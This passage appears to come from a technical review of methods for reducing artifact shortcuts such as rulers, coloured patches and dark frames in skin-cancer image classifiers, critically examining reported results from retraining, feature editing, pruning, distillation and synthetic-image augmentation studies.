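Retraining only the last layer changes how much weight each of the network's features gets, without changing the features themselves. This more than doubled worst-group accuracy when the retraining images were balanced by group. The network therefore already had the features needed to recognise these cancers, as results from NoiseCrop and Test-Time Selection had suggested for other artifacts.

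Le and colleagues' method, PruSC, removes about half of the network's connections. It first clusters the training images by the network's features, on the assumption that images with the same artifact lie close together. It then learns which connections to keep, using a loss that draws together images with the same diagnosis from different clusters and pushes apart images in the same cluster. Finally, it trains the remaining network briefly on a small set balanced by diagnosis.

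Group DRO and last-layer retraining had an advantage in this test because their training images included patches pasted in the same way. PruSC was trained without any malignant lesions with patches, so its 75.1% worst-group accuracy is better evidence that a developer can weaken a shortcut without examples that contradict it, though it still misclassified a quarter of the images in that group.

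## Penalising or editing artifact features inside the model

Many networks already have useful lesion features but rely too much on artifacts. Some methods try to reduce this reliance directly by penalising the network during training for using the artifact, suppressing the artifact in its internal features, or changing the weights and units that respond to it.

### Penalising the importance of patches

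Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, added a second term to the training loss:

Loss = prediction error + λ × Σ |β(patch) − target|

Here β(patch) is the patch's contribution to the network's output, the target is zero, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate β, the program splits the signal at every layer into a part from the patch's pixels and a part from everything else. At the output, the two parts add up to the network's raw score. Leaving aside a rescaling step, if a lesion's benign score is 3.0 and the patch contributes 2.0 of that, the penalty is 2.0 × λ. The network can avoid the penalty by relying more on the lesion, but it can also do so by relying on a ruler or the lighting, because the penalty covers only the marked pixels.

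Rieger and colleagues tested this on 21,654 ISIC images, of which 19,372 were benign and 2,282 malignant. Patches appeared in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. They trained only the final layers of a VGG16 network and averaged the results of three runs. They also tried an older penalty on the gradient, which is how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. F1 in the table combines sensitivity with the share of flagged lesions that are malignant.

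| Training | AUC, images without patches | F1, images without patches | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, patch images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Importance penalty | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

The importance penalty improved every score, but only by 0.01 to 0.02 over leaving out the patch images. The gradient penalty did badly, though the researchers had to run it with small batches and little tuning because of memory limits.

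These scores can't show whether the network stopped using patches. Since about half the benign images have one, the AUC on all images is roughly the average of the AUC against benign lesions with patches and the AUC against those without. By that calculation, the AUC against patched benign lesions was about 0.99 with the penalty, 0.99 with ordinary training and 0.98 for the network trained without patches. The differences are within rounding error. A network can score that well by using the patch, or because the patched lesions are easier to recognise as benign. Malignant lesions with patches would have separated the two explanations, but the test set had none. The remaining evidence is a set of saliency maps in which the patches had less importance after training, and such maps are unreliable.

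An experiment with handwritten digits shows more clearly what the penalty can do. When a grey square in a corner revealed the digit, the penalty raised test accuracy from 60.1% to 97.2%. When the digit's own colour revealed it and the test reversed the colours, accuracy rose from 0.2% to only 31.0%, where guessing would give 10%. The method therefore seems better suited to a separate object such as a patch than to a tint that covers the lesion.

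### Suppressing an artifact direction

A tint has no outline to mark, but it may still have a direction in the network's feature space. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, measure how strongly an image shows an artifact by projecting its features a onto the artifact's direction h:

s = hᵀa

*Class Artifact Compensation*, or ClArC, uses such a direction to make the artifact uninformative. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) introduced it, with a title that refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. If h has length 1, the method replaces the features of every image with

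a′ = a − (hᵀa)h + c × h

so that every image has the same value, c, along the artifact direction. The projective version, P-ClArC, sets c to a value typical of images without the artifact. The augmentative version, A-ClArC, sets it to a value typical of images with the artifact.

Suppose a network's malignancy score is the evidence from the lesion minus the patch value, which is 4 with a patch and 0 without one. A melanoma with lesion evidence of 2 scores 2 without a patch and −2 with one. P-ClArC sets the patch value to 0 for every image, so the melanoma scores 2 with or without a patch. A-ClArC sets it to 4, so the melanoma always scores −2 and the network misses it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that this is why A-ClArC needs fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the patch value is the same for every image, so the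 later layers must learn to separate the diagnoses without it.

A third version, RR-ClArC, penalises the network's sensitivity to changes along the direction, so it closely resembles the importance penalty. According to the same reproducibility study, it generally works better than the other two.

All three versions depend on an accurate direction. Pahde and colleagues point out that a direction taken from a linear classifier can pick up distracting signals, and they recommend a method based on how the features vary with the artifact label. They also warn that artifacts and valid features can be entangled. For example, a network may represent the colours of a suspicious lesion together with natural variation in skin tone. Because patches appear only beside benign lesions, the patch direction also points partly from malignant to benign. Comparing only benign images, with and without patches,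 would remove that part but would not remove differences between the clinics that took the images.

Editing a network along a badly chosen direction can greatly reduce its accuracy. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) added a logo to half the training images of one class in CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs. The network then recognised 94.4% of that class's test images without the logo and 100% with it. P-ClArC, using 20 cleaned images, reduced these figures to 16.9% and 17.1%, so the logo made almost no difference but the network missed most images of the class. A-ClArC preserved much more of the accuracy, at 76.8% and 79.3%.

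### Red colour in a CLIP classifier

A developer can also randomise the artifact direction during training. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) did this in *From What to How* for a melanoma classifier built on CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with text. They used WhyLesion-CLIP, a version for skin lesions, to extract features from ISIC 2019 images of 3,629 melanomas and 4,000 other lesions, then trained a linear classifier on those features.

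To see what the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that here rewrote the list of numbers representing each image as a combination of at most 64 components from a dictionary of 30,000. Two of the most influential components responded to a red or pink hue, apparently in the background, and both counted against a melanoma prediction.

The researchers then doubled the red channel of the test images, up to the maximum brightness. Accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier caught about a quarter fewer melanomas, but its balanced accuracy fell only from 74.3% to 71.4%, so a developer who looked only at that figure could easily have missed the problem.

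For the remedy, they took images of non-melanomas and subtracted the average features of the least red ones from those of the reddest ones. This gave a red direction, u, that did not simply lead from melanomas to other lesions. They then retrained the classifier on features x′ with random amounts of red added or removed:

x′ = x + α × (p − 0.5) × u

Here p is a random number between 0 and 1, and α, set to 0.5, controls the strength of the noise. If the classifier responds strongly to u, the noise makes its predictions erratic and raises its training loss, so it learns to respond less to u. After this training, adding red to the test images lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6.

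Both colour components also became less influential, but one now pointed towards melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the component responds specifically to redness in the lesion, because some melanomas have little pigment and look pink or red. But they had identified it as a background hue, and the retraining included nothing to make it distinguish red lesions from red skin. If it still responds to the background, the classifier may now raise false alarms on reddish images, whereas before it missed melanomas in them.

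The sign may also have changed because the noise discourages only the total response to u, which may involve several components. Suppose that adding red raises a "red" and a "pink" component by one unit each, and that their weights for melanoma are −2 and −1, for a total response of −3. Changing the weights to +0.5 and −0.5 would bring the total to zero, but the red component would then count towards melanoma. The remaining loss of 5.1 points fits this explanation. Added red still pushed the classifier away from melanoma overall, so other components must have outweighed the one that changed sign.

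The smaller loss is good evidence that the classifier relies less on an overall red tint. It is still unclear whether the component's new role is a repair or a shift. Adding red to the lesion alone, and then to the surrounding skin alone, using lesion outlines, would help to settle this. Doubling the red channel is a crude edit that can wash out detail in bright skin, so the colour cue may not account for all of the original loss.

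### Rewriting a layer's response to patches

Yang and colleagues changed the network's weights directly, using pairs of images with and without a patch. They made the pairs by hand, covering each patch in a benign image with skin from elsewhere in the picture. The method treats a layer as a memory that turns an input, or key, into an output, or value. The key k comes from the patched image and the value v from its cleaned copy. The edit changes the layer's weights W so that the patched image produces the output of the clean one:

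W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

C records how the layer's usual inputs vary together, and the program looks for the vector Λ that brings the output closest to v. In the simplest case, where C is the identity matrix and k has length 1, Λ is v − Wk. The edited layer then gives exactly v for the patched image, and its response to any input perpendicular to k stays the same. The edit is small because the network already responds suitably to clean images and only has to treat patched ones the same way.

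The best layer to edit varies between networks, so the program estimates how much each layer contributes to the difference between the two predictions, edits the layer with the highest estimate, and checks the result. It repeats this until the difference is small enough or overall accuracy has fallen too far. For the ISIC experiment, the researchers allowed a loss of 5 percentage points.

The test used an EfficientNet-B4 network and ten cleaned images. In the table, "fine-tuning" means retraining the last convolutional layer on cleaned images.

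| Method | Cleaned images | Accuracy, overall | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, images with patches | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | 79.0% | 61.5% | 87.5% | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 79.5% | 62.0% | 83.0% | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5% | 53.0% | 64.5% | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 79.5% | 54.5% | 59.5% | 5.0 |
| Editing the last layer only | 10 | 79.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 4.5 |
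| Editing the selected layers | 10 | 80.0% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 1.5 |

The uncorrected network's high score on images with patches, 87.5%, is a warning sign because all the patched lesions are benign. A network that called every lesion with a patch benign would score 100% on these images without using the lesion at all, but it would miss every melanoma with a patch beside it. The edit lowered the score to 62.5% and left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged, so it probably removed much of the patch's influence. A-ClArC also closed most of the gap, but accuracy on clean images fell by 7 points.

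Equal accuracy may not be the right goal, though. The two sets probably show different lesions, and the patched ones may be easier to classify, as Nauta and colleagues suggested of their own images. A classifier that used only the lesion might therefore still be much more accurate on the patched set, and an edit that closed this gap could be an overcorrection. Comparing each lesion with its own cleaned copy would avoid the problem.

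The test also leaves out the most dangerous case, a patch beside a malignant lesion, and doesn't measure whether editing makes the network rely more on rulers or dark corners. All the accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which would fit sets of about 200 images. On sets of that size, the difference between the two editing methods is about six images.

### Removing the units that carry an artifact

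Pruning switches off individual units permanently, whereas Test-Time Selection mutes channels for one image at a time. Pruning works best if only a few units respond to the artifact and they respond to nothing else, but Pahde and colleagues note that often neither is true. Several units may respond to the same artifact, so removing one leaves the others in place. A single unit may also respond to several unrelated things, so removing it also removes useful features.

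*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) compared pruning with retraining on a VGG16 melanoma classifier. Its search tool, SemanticLens, finds units that match a text description such as "ruler" by comparing the description with the images that most activate each unit. Only retraining significantly reduced the artifacts' influence.

At the 2024 ISIC workshop, Bissoto presented BiasPruner, a method that doesn't need artifact labels. It first trains a network in a way that encourages shortcuts. Within each diagnosis, it then separates the images that are easy for the network to classify from the hard ones. Units that respond strongly to the easy images and weakly to the hard ones get a high bias score. BiasPruner removes these units and fine-tunes the rest of the network with a weighted loss.

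The idea should suit coloured patches, because Garg and colleagues found with their tree that most patched benign lesions are easy for networks to classify. But an image can also be easy because the lesion is a textbook example, and pruning the units that respond to such lesions would remove medical evidence. Bissoto's results concern skin tone in Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of clinical photographs, so they don't establish how well the method works on artifacts. On that dataset, pruning improved balanced accuracy and fairness between skin tones and made skin tone harder to predict from the network's features.

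### Learning from a specialist teacher

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, used it to steer a student away from shortcuts absent from its teacher's training data. The student trained on 80% of their ISIC 2017 training images, to which they had added a shortcut correlated with one of the two classes. The teacher trained on the other 20%, about 220 images, without the shortcut.

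They attached small classifiers to the intermediate layers of both networks, and the student's loss included the disagreement between them:

Loss = diagnosis error + Σ KL(student's prediction at layer i, teacher's prediction at layer i)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two predictions agree and grows as they differ more. If a planted mark makes the student confident at an early layer where the teacher is still unsure, the loss rises.

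The shortcuts were faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, and a small square in a random place. Each matched the label perfectly in the training images but was equally common in both classes in the test images. The table gives AUCs for a ResNet-18 network.

| Training | Noise | Fixed square | Random square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no planted shortcut | 0.749 | 0.809 | 0.808 |
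| Ordinary, with the shortcut | 0.521 | 0.600 | 0.612 |
| Distillation at the output only | 0.632 | 0.667 | 0.713 |
| Penalty on confident intermediate layers, no teacher | 0.753 | 0.731 | 0.696 |
| Distillation at intermediate layers and output | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.805 |

Full distillation brought the student's performance close to that of a network never trained on the shortcut, while imitating the teacher only at the output worked much less well. The confidence penalty used no teacher or clean training images, yet it recovered all the performance lost to noise and over half of that lost to a fixed square. Some of the benefit of distillation may come from preventing early confidence rather than from what the teacher has learned about lesions.

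Boland and colleagues also planted two shortcuts at once, each linked to a different class. A remedy that weakened only one would have let the student rely on the other. At every strength they tested, the distilled student outperformed group DRO and Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to images a first network misclassified. In most cases it also stayed close to the network trained without shortcuts. Few experiments on skin images test so directly whether a model shifts its reliance to another cue, although this one covers only the two planted cues.

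Real artifacts would be harder to handle. The ISIC images already contained rulers, hair and dark corners, so the teacher could have learned shortcuts from these and passed those shortcuts on. The researchers also decided when to stop training by using validation images in which the planted shortcut was equally common in both classes, and a developer can't assemble such a set for an unknown artifact. Their classes were unusual too, because they grouped seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless, with melanomas as malignant.

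Distillation substantially reduced the student's reliance on the planted shortcuts even when the teacher had only 56 images, but the teacher's images may have to be very clean. In a similar experiment on chest X-rays, the student's performance worsened noticeably when noise or a fixed square appeared in 5% of the teacher's images of disease, though a square in a random place did little harm even at 15%. For skin images, patches and rulers are easy enough to exclude by eye from a few hundred pictures, but a camera's faint colour cast could be hard to see and still easy for the teacher to learn.

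## Adding artifacts to training images so that they stop predicting the label

Removing an artifact from the training images doesn't prepare a network for clinical images that contain it. After Nauta and colleagues inpainted the patches and retrained their network, pasting a patch onto images of cancers still made the network miss many of them. The opposite approach is to add the artifact to more of the training images, both benign and malignant, until it no longer predicts the diagnosis.

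### Equal rates and matched pairs

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a lesion with a patch beside it is malignant:

P(malignant | patch) = P(malignant) × P(patch | malignant) / P(patch)

If patches are equally common beside malignant and benign lesions, P(patch | malignant) equals P(patch), and the two cancel in Bayes' rule. A lesion with a patch is then as likely to be malignant as any other lesion, so the patch alone doesn't help predict the label.

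In the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues used, 46.5% of the benign lesions had a patch and none of the malignant ones did. To equalise the rates, a developer would have to add a patch to about 1,165 of the 2,506 malignant images.

| Images | Benign | Malignant | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, with a patch | 8,973 | 0 | 0% |
| Before, without a patch | 10,325 | 2,506 | 19.5% |
| After, with a patch | 8,973 | 1,165 | 11.5% |
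| After, without a patch | 10,325 | 1,341 | 11.5% |

A stricter method trains on pairs. For each image x, the developer makes a copy x′ that differs only in the artifact, and the program penalises any difference between the two predictions:

Loss = diagnosis error on x and x′ + λ × (f(x) − f(x′))²

Here f is the predicted probability of malignancy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a lesion scores 0.7 without a ruler and 0.9 with one, the penalty is 0.04 × λ. Making an artifact equally common in benign and malignant images only removes the reward for using it, whereas the penalty discourages any response to it, including one that arises because ink looks like part of a lesion. The penalty works on pixels much as randomising a feature direction works inside the model. The main experiments on skin artifacts have used edited images without this penalty.

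Even after the patches are balanced, all the real ones are beside benign lesions and all the pasted ones are beside malignant lesions. If pasted patches have sharper edges or different lighting, a network could use that difference to classify all 10,138 images with patches correctly. The developer could avoid this by replacing the real patches with pasted ones, so that both diagnoses have the same kind.

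Pasting a patch beside a melanoma from another hospital doesn't reproduce the lighting, cameras or patients of the clinics that used patches, so any other features that identify those clinics still predict "benign".

### Rulers at three levels of correlation

Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* to detect shortcuts, but it also supports the principle that artifacts should be equally common in malignant and benign images. They trained networks on three selections of ISIC 2018 images, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the malignant lesions had rulers. In the 50% selection, half of the benign lesions also had rulers.

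A diffusion model then added rulers to test images or removed them. A separate ruler detector guided the edits, and a mask restored the original pixels wherever an edit made little difference.

With the fully correlated training set, removing a ruler shifted the predicted probability by an average of 0.15, and adding one shifted it by 0.20 in the opposite direction. With the balanced set, the average shifts were 0.04 and 0.03. AUC on a balanced test set was 0.70 after fully correlated training and 0.85 after balanced training. This study therefore measured reliance, and balancing removed most of the consistent shift toward one diagnosis.

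The mean absolute deviation, which ignores direction, fell only from 0.19 to 0.09. Much of the remaining 0.09 may come from the editing. Weng and colleagues warn that a generator can change signs of disease along with the ruler, so they trained the ruler detector only on images of diseased skin to limit this. They suggested adding the edited images to the training data but did not try it. Their balanced set used real photographs, which also avoided the problem of pasted artifacts looking different from real ones.

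### Pasting frames and rulers at random

In *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023) added artifacts during training. They pasted black frames (their term for dark corners and black edges) or rulers onto each image with a fixed probability p, regardless of the diagnosis.

Randomly pasting artifacts onto training images weakens the link between artifact and diagnosis without fully removing it. In the labelled sample, frames appeared in 26.1% of malignant images and 5.2% of benign ones, a gap of about 21 points. Pasting a frame onto each image with probability p = 0.5 raises the rates to 63.0% and 52.6%, which halves the gap to about 10 points. The gap closes only at p = 1, but then the network never trains on an image without a frame.

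They measured reliance with counterfactual bias insertion: inserting the artifact into every test image and counting how many decisions change. They used about 7,500 test images and five frames that had not appeared in training. The table compares ordinary training with the value of p that gave the fewest changed decisions.

| Network | Artifact | Changed decisions, ordinary → targeted | F1, original images | F1, artifact inserted |
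|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | Frame | 1,929 → 50 | 88.2% → 88.2% | 51.9% → 87.1% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Frame | 504 → 187 | 86.6% → 83.2% | 73.8% → 78.6% |
| Vision transformer | Frame | 5,014 → 87 | 88.9% → 90.3% | 32.2% → 88.5% |
| DenseNet121 | Ruler | 142 → 77 | 89.6% → 89.8% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | Ruler | 173 → 93 | 87.9% → 88.6% | 76.7% → 86.6% |
| Vision transformer | Ruler | 189 → 34 | 88.9% → 78.8% | 87.5% → 78.5% |

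Adding a frame to an image changed two thirds of the ordinary transformer's decisions, all from benign to malignant. After targeted training, it changed about 1%.

The ruler results are harder to interpret. In the labelled sample, rulers were more common beside malignant lesions (29.3%) than benign ones (21.1%). If the ordinary networks had learned this link, pasting in a ruler should have shifted their decisions towards malignant, but most of the decisions that changed went from malignant to benign. The pasted rulers may just have disturbed the networks, in which case the training made them less sensitive to the disturbance and did not remove a shortcut.

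The increase in errors was not negligible for some networks, although Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe it that way. The transformer trained with rulers lost about 10 points of F1 on the original images, and did worse than the ordinary transformer even on images with rulers. EfficientNet-B2 trained with frames lost 3 points at its best setting and more than 13 at p = 1.

The researchers also tested only pasted artifacts, and a network could learn to ignore a crisp black overlay but still use the soft shading from a real lens. They tested each network only on the type of artifact they had pasted into its training images, so they would have missed a network that stopped relying on frames and started relying on rulers.

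### Generated images that inherit the artifact

Developers often add fully synthetic images to a training set because images of melanoma are scarce. Many of these come from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. A GAN learns to reproduce the artifacts along with the lesions.

In *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022) labelled artifacts by hand in 2,000 real and 4,000 generated images. Half of the generated images came from a conditional GAN that generates both benign and malignant lesions, and half came from a separate GAN for each diagnosis. The table shows how many images per 1,000 had each artifact.

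| Images | Frame, benign | Frame, malignant | Ruler, benign | Ruler, malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 57 | 251 | 211 | 287 |
| Conditional GAN | 84 | 365 | 186 | 110 |
| Separate GANs | 78 | 381 | 94 | 41 |

By these counts, the correlation between frames and malignancy rose from 0.27 in the real images to 0.34 with the conditional GAN and 0.36 with the separate GANs. The counts understate the change, because the generated benign images had only faint or very thin frames, while the malignant ones had large black frames or strong shading. Rarer artifacts such as short hair nearly vanished. The correlation between rulers and malignancy reversed, so generating images doesn't always strengthen the correlations found in the real ones.

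The effect on classifiers was less consistent. Mikołajczyk and colleagues added 15,000 generated malignant images to the real training data and repeated the insertion test. Inserting a frame changed an average of 129 decisions with real data alone, 223 with images from the conditional GAN, and 59 with images from the separate GANs. Inserting dense hair changed 109, 439 and 122 decisions, respectively. The conditional GAN made classifiers more sensitive to both artifacts, but the separate GANs seem to have reduced reliance on frames, even though their images linked frames to malignancy more strongly.

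Some of that improvement may be luck in the choice of frames. With real data, the standard deviation across the five frames was nearly as large as the average, and the medians for real data and separate GANs (77 and 51) were much closer together than the averages.

Another possibility is that the classifier learned to recognise generated images. All 15,000 of them were malignant, so any trace of the generator predicted malignancy perfectly, and the classifier could rely less on their frames. Such traces can be large. Before Rahman and colleagues corrected their diffusion model, about four in five of the generated images they checked had an average colour outside the range that covers 99% of real images. This can't be the whole explanation, because the conditional GAN's images would have allowed the same kind of shortcut.

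Common measures of image quality are poor predictors of whether generated images will improve a classifier. Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, used 16 such measures to select training images from a pool of 275,472. Selecting by the most popular measure produced the best classifier for one type of lesion but had no measurable advantage over random selection for another. They evaluated the images by diagnostic performance and by whether the generator had copied its training photographs, but did not evaluate them for artifacts.

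### Repainting everything but the lesion

A generator is safer to use if it repaints only the area around the real lesion. Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, tried this on a trap set in which all 228 malignant training images had rulers and none of the 811 benign ones did. They also had 100 unlabelled images in which the benign lesions had rulers and the malignant ones did not. They trained a diffusion model on the backgrounds of those 100 images, used it to repaint the skin around the training lesions, and added the repainted images to the originals.

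The test set had 140 images that followed the training pattern and 140 that reversed it. The last column shows the average of the two accuracies. The reference classifier in the last row was trained on a larger set with both kinds of image.

| Training | Same pattern | Reversed pattern | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 14.6% | 53.8% |
| Lesion only, background masked | 67.1% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
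| MaskMedPaint | 74.6% | 34.4% | 54.5% |
| Reference classifier | 62.8% | 74.2% | 68.5% |

A classifier that used only the ruler would score 100% on one pattern, 0% on the other and 50% on average. Repainting roughly halved the gap between the two patterns, which is good evidence that the network relied less on rulers. But the average barely changed, so the network did not get much better at recognising malignant lesions. Simple masking narrowed the gap further.

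One likely reason is that the generator added a ruler to only 39.3% of the benign images and removed one from only 46.9% of the malignant ones. If the training set contained one repainted copy of each original, about 77% of its malignant images would still have rulers, compared with 20% of its benign ones. When Jin and colleagues had the diffusion model generate the whole picture, this didn't correct the bias at all. They also note that the method can't deal with artifacts on the lesion, and that the generator tends to memorise the target images when there are only 10 to 20 of them.

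Several other diffusion studies focus on skin tone. *DermDiff* (2025) generated 60,000 images balanced by skin tone and diagnosis, and reported accuracy, F1 and AUC for each tone. *A Generative AI Approach for Reducing Skin Tone Bias* (2026) added 808 generated images of lesions on dark skin. More varied training images may well help, but scores by skin tone don't measure how a classifier responds to a ruler or a patch.

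### Simulated artifacts in OASIS

A simulator lets the developer choose which images get an artifact. In *OASIS*, Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues (2026) build a three-dimensional model of skin with layers, blood vessels, hair and a growing lesion. They place the artifact in the scene and then calculate how light would reach the camera. They model calibration charts, which appear as coloured patches, as blue or yellow spheres near the edge of the view, and rulers as rows of small rectangular markers. A black ring below the camera makes a dark frame. For hair and vessels, they change the skin model itself. The artifacts are therefore lit with the rest of the scene, unlike artifacts pasted onto an image.

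The public set has 48,642 simulated images with exact outlines of the lesions and artifacts. To test these images, Sizikova and colleagues replaced varying shares of the 1,815 real ISIC 2018 training images with simulated ones that contained a given artifact. They then trained a model to outline lesions and tested it on 520 real images. On darker skin, the simulated images improved the outlines for every artifact tested, and for hair and rulers they helped more than additional real images did. On lighter skin, they had no significant effect.

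The skin tone labels behind the gain on dark skin may be unreliable, because the researchers estimated skin tone from the colour of the skin in each photograph. Attia and Mukherjee abandoned the same measure after finding that it often picked up shadows and hair. Some images labelled "dark skin" may therefore be dark photographs of lighter skin.

OASIS has not yet been shown to reduce diagnostic shortcuts. Sizikova and colleagues chose not to run diagnosis experiments because a simulated lesion has no biopsy result and represents no particular disease. A developer could instead use the simulated pairs to train an image editor that adds charts to real melanomas. The researchers trained such an editor, which inserted all five artifacts convincingly but did poorly at removing real rulers and charts. By default, the simulator adds rulers, charts and frames only when the lesion is small. Anyone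 training a classifier on the simulated images would have to change this setting to avoid creating a new link between artifacts and lesion size.

### CAMEO and the skin around the lesion

CAMEO (Attia and Mukherjee, September 2026) also keeps the lesion and repaints the rest of the image, but it uses a simple texture in one of six skin tones instead of a generated background. It locates the lesion with the classifier's own saliency maps, after deleting any signal from the upper right corner, where HAM10000 images often have a ruler. If adding invisible noise to an image changes its map, CAMEO makes two repainted copies of that image instead of one and varies their skin tones more.

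Repainting the backgrounds of 150 lesion images in six skin tones changed 19.8% of an ordinary network's decisions and 5.4% of CAMEO's. Over five training runs, repainting the test images lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for the ordinary network and 2.1 points for CAMEO. This is decent evidence that CAMEO relies less on the background. The skin tones themselves contributed little, since training with random textures worked as well (81.6% accuracy on repainted images, against 81.0% with skin tones). A version trained with flat colour fills reached only 56.4%, probably because the fill itself had become a shortcut.

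*CAMEO* claims in its abstract that these gains come "at no cost to accuracy". That is fair for the HAM10000 test, where the loss of 1.2 points was not significant. The results on 100 ISIC images of dark skin are much less favourable. Attia and Mukherjee also scored the 63 of these images that most resembled the training data.

| Training | HAM10000 accuracy | Dark skin, all 100 | Dark skin, 63 images | AUC, 63 images |
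|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all 6,998 images | 74.3% | 82.0% | 85.7% | 0.861 |
| Ordinary, balanced subset of 1,548 | 84.8% | 64.0% | 81.0% | 0.796 |
| CAMEO, balanced subset | 83.6% | 66.0% | 79.4% | 0.676 |
| CAMEO, all images, only melanomas repainted | 79.5% | 63.0% | 77.8% | 0.726 |

Both ordinary networks scored higher than CAMEO's 79.4% on the same 63 images, although the paper's conclusion describes CAMEO's result as "comparable to or better than" theirs. CAMEO classified only one fewer image correctly than the balanced network, but its AUC was 0.12 lower, and on all 100 images it made 16 more errors than the network trained on the full set.

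The last row shows the risk of unequal rates. With the full training set, Attia and Mukherjee repainted only melanomas, so every image with a synthetic background was a melanoma. Accuracy on dark skin was 19 points lower than with ordinary training on the same photographs.

The background test also favours CAMEO. The program cut out the test lesions with the same kind of rough mask it had used in training, and the masks' average overlap with the dermatologists' outlines was only 0.42 (Jaccard index). CAMEO had trained on such composites and the ordinary network had not, so some of its stability may come from familiarity with badly cut edges. The researchers also did not test its response to rulers, although they name rulers as one of the shortcuts they want to remove.

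*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* ran a fairer test. It audited with a different generator from the one used in training, and it compared edited images with repeated originals and with ordinary random alterations, keeping all the training sets the same size. The edited images reduced the classifier's reliance on the shortcut, the angle of the X-ray, without making it worse at recognising disease. The same design would suit rulers and patches, and real paired photographs such as the Heidelberg set could provide a further check for ink.

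## Whether gains carry over to images from other clinics

A clinic needs a classifier that works on its own patients, so many experiments on remedies include an external test set of images from a source that supplied no training images. Results have been mixed. Masking lowered balanced accuracy on images from two German hospitals, adversarial unlearning lowered slightly more external scores than it raised, and group DRO helped on PH2 but not on the dermoscopic Atlas images. These scores are hard to interpret because images from a new source differ from the training images in much more than their artifacts.

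### What changes along with the artifacts

Images from another clinic usually come from a different camera, and they may be clinical rather than dermoscopic. The patients may also have different skin tones and diseases. So if a remedy raises a classifier's score on these images, the classifier may be relying less on rulers, or it may only have become less sensitive to lighting.

A lower score is just as ambiguous, because some shortcuts also work at other clinics. In the invented example with rulers and dark corners, the classifier that used only the lesion was right 65% of the time. Suppose a second clinic also measures suspicious lesions, so that rulers again match the diagnosis in 70% of images. A classifier that relies on rulers would score five points higher there than the lesion classifier, and a remedy that made it use only the lesion would look harmful. But the ruler mostly reflects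 the suspicion of whoever placed it, so relying on it adds little to what the clinic's staff already know.

A classifier's score can change a great deal just because the mix of lesions changes. In *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis (PROVE-AI study)*, Marchetti, Cowen and colleagues (2023) tested the algorithm that won the 2020 ISIC contest on 603 lesions that dermatologists in New York and New Jersey had decided to biopsy. Its AUC was 0.949 in the contest and 0.857 in the clinics. On just the contest images with a diagnosis confirmed under the microscope, its AUC was 0.854. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from harder lesions rather than a failure to transfer, since a mole that worries a dermatologist is harder to classify than an obviously harmless one.

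Even within this one study, the specificity of the same classifier at the same threshold ranged from 0% to 45% across the five dermatologists who enrolled the most lesions.

In the same study, melanomas made up 16.9% of the lesions surrounded by sun-damaged skin and 8.2% of the others, so sun damage was informative about melanoma risk in these clinics. The classifier correctly classified as benign only 33.3% of the benign lesions in sun-damaged skin, compared with 60.3% of the other benign lesions. Hiding the surrounding skin might reduce these false alarms, but it would also remove a real sign of risk. The figures don't establish that the classifier used the surrounding skin, because sun damage is associated with age and the lesions may also differ.

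### The 2019 ISIC contest

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) is the largest analysis to cover both image sources and artifacts. It examined 129 algorithms from 64 teams on 8,238 test images. The training images came from HAM10000 and the Barcelona hospital. The test set included images from those two collections and from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina, which supplied no training images.

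The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the HAM10000 test images and 58.8% on the Barcelona ones. Both collections had supplied training images, so this drop is not evidence that classifiers fail at new hospitals. The Barcelona images are harder. They include lesions on nails and mucous membranes, and the test set added diseases absent from training. Median balanced accuracy across the algorithms was 68% on HAM10000, 49% on the Barcelona images of diseases seen in training, and 42% when the new diseases were included. The new diseases therefore explain about a quarter of the gap between the medians.

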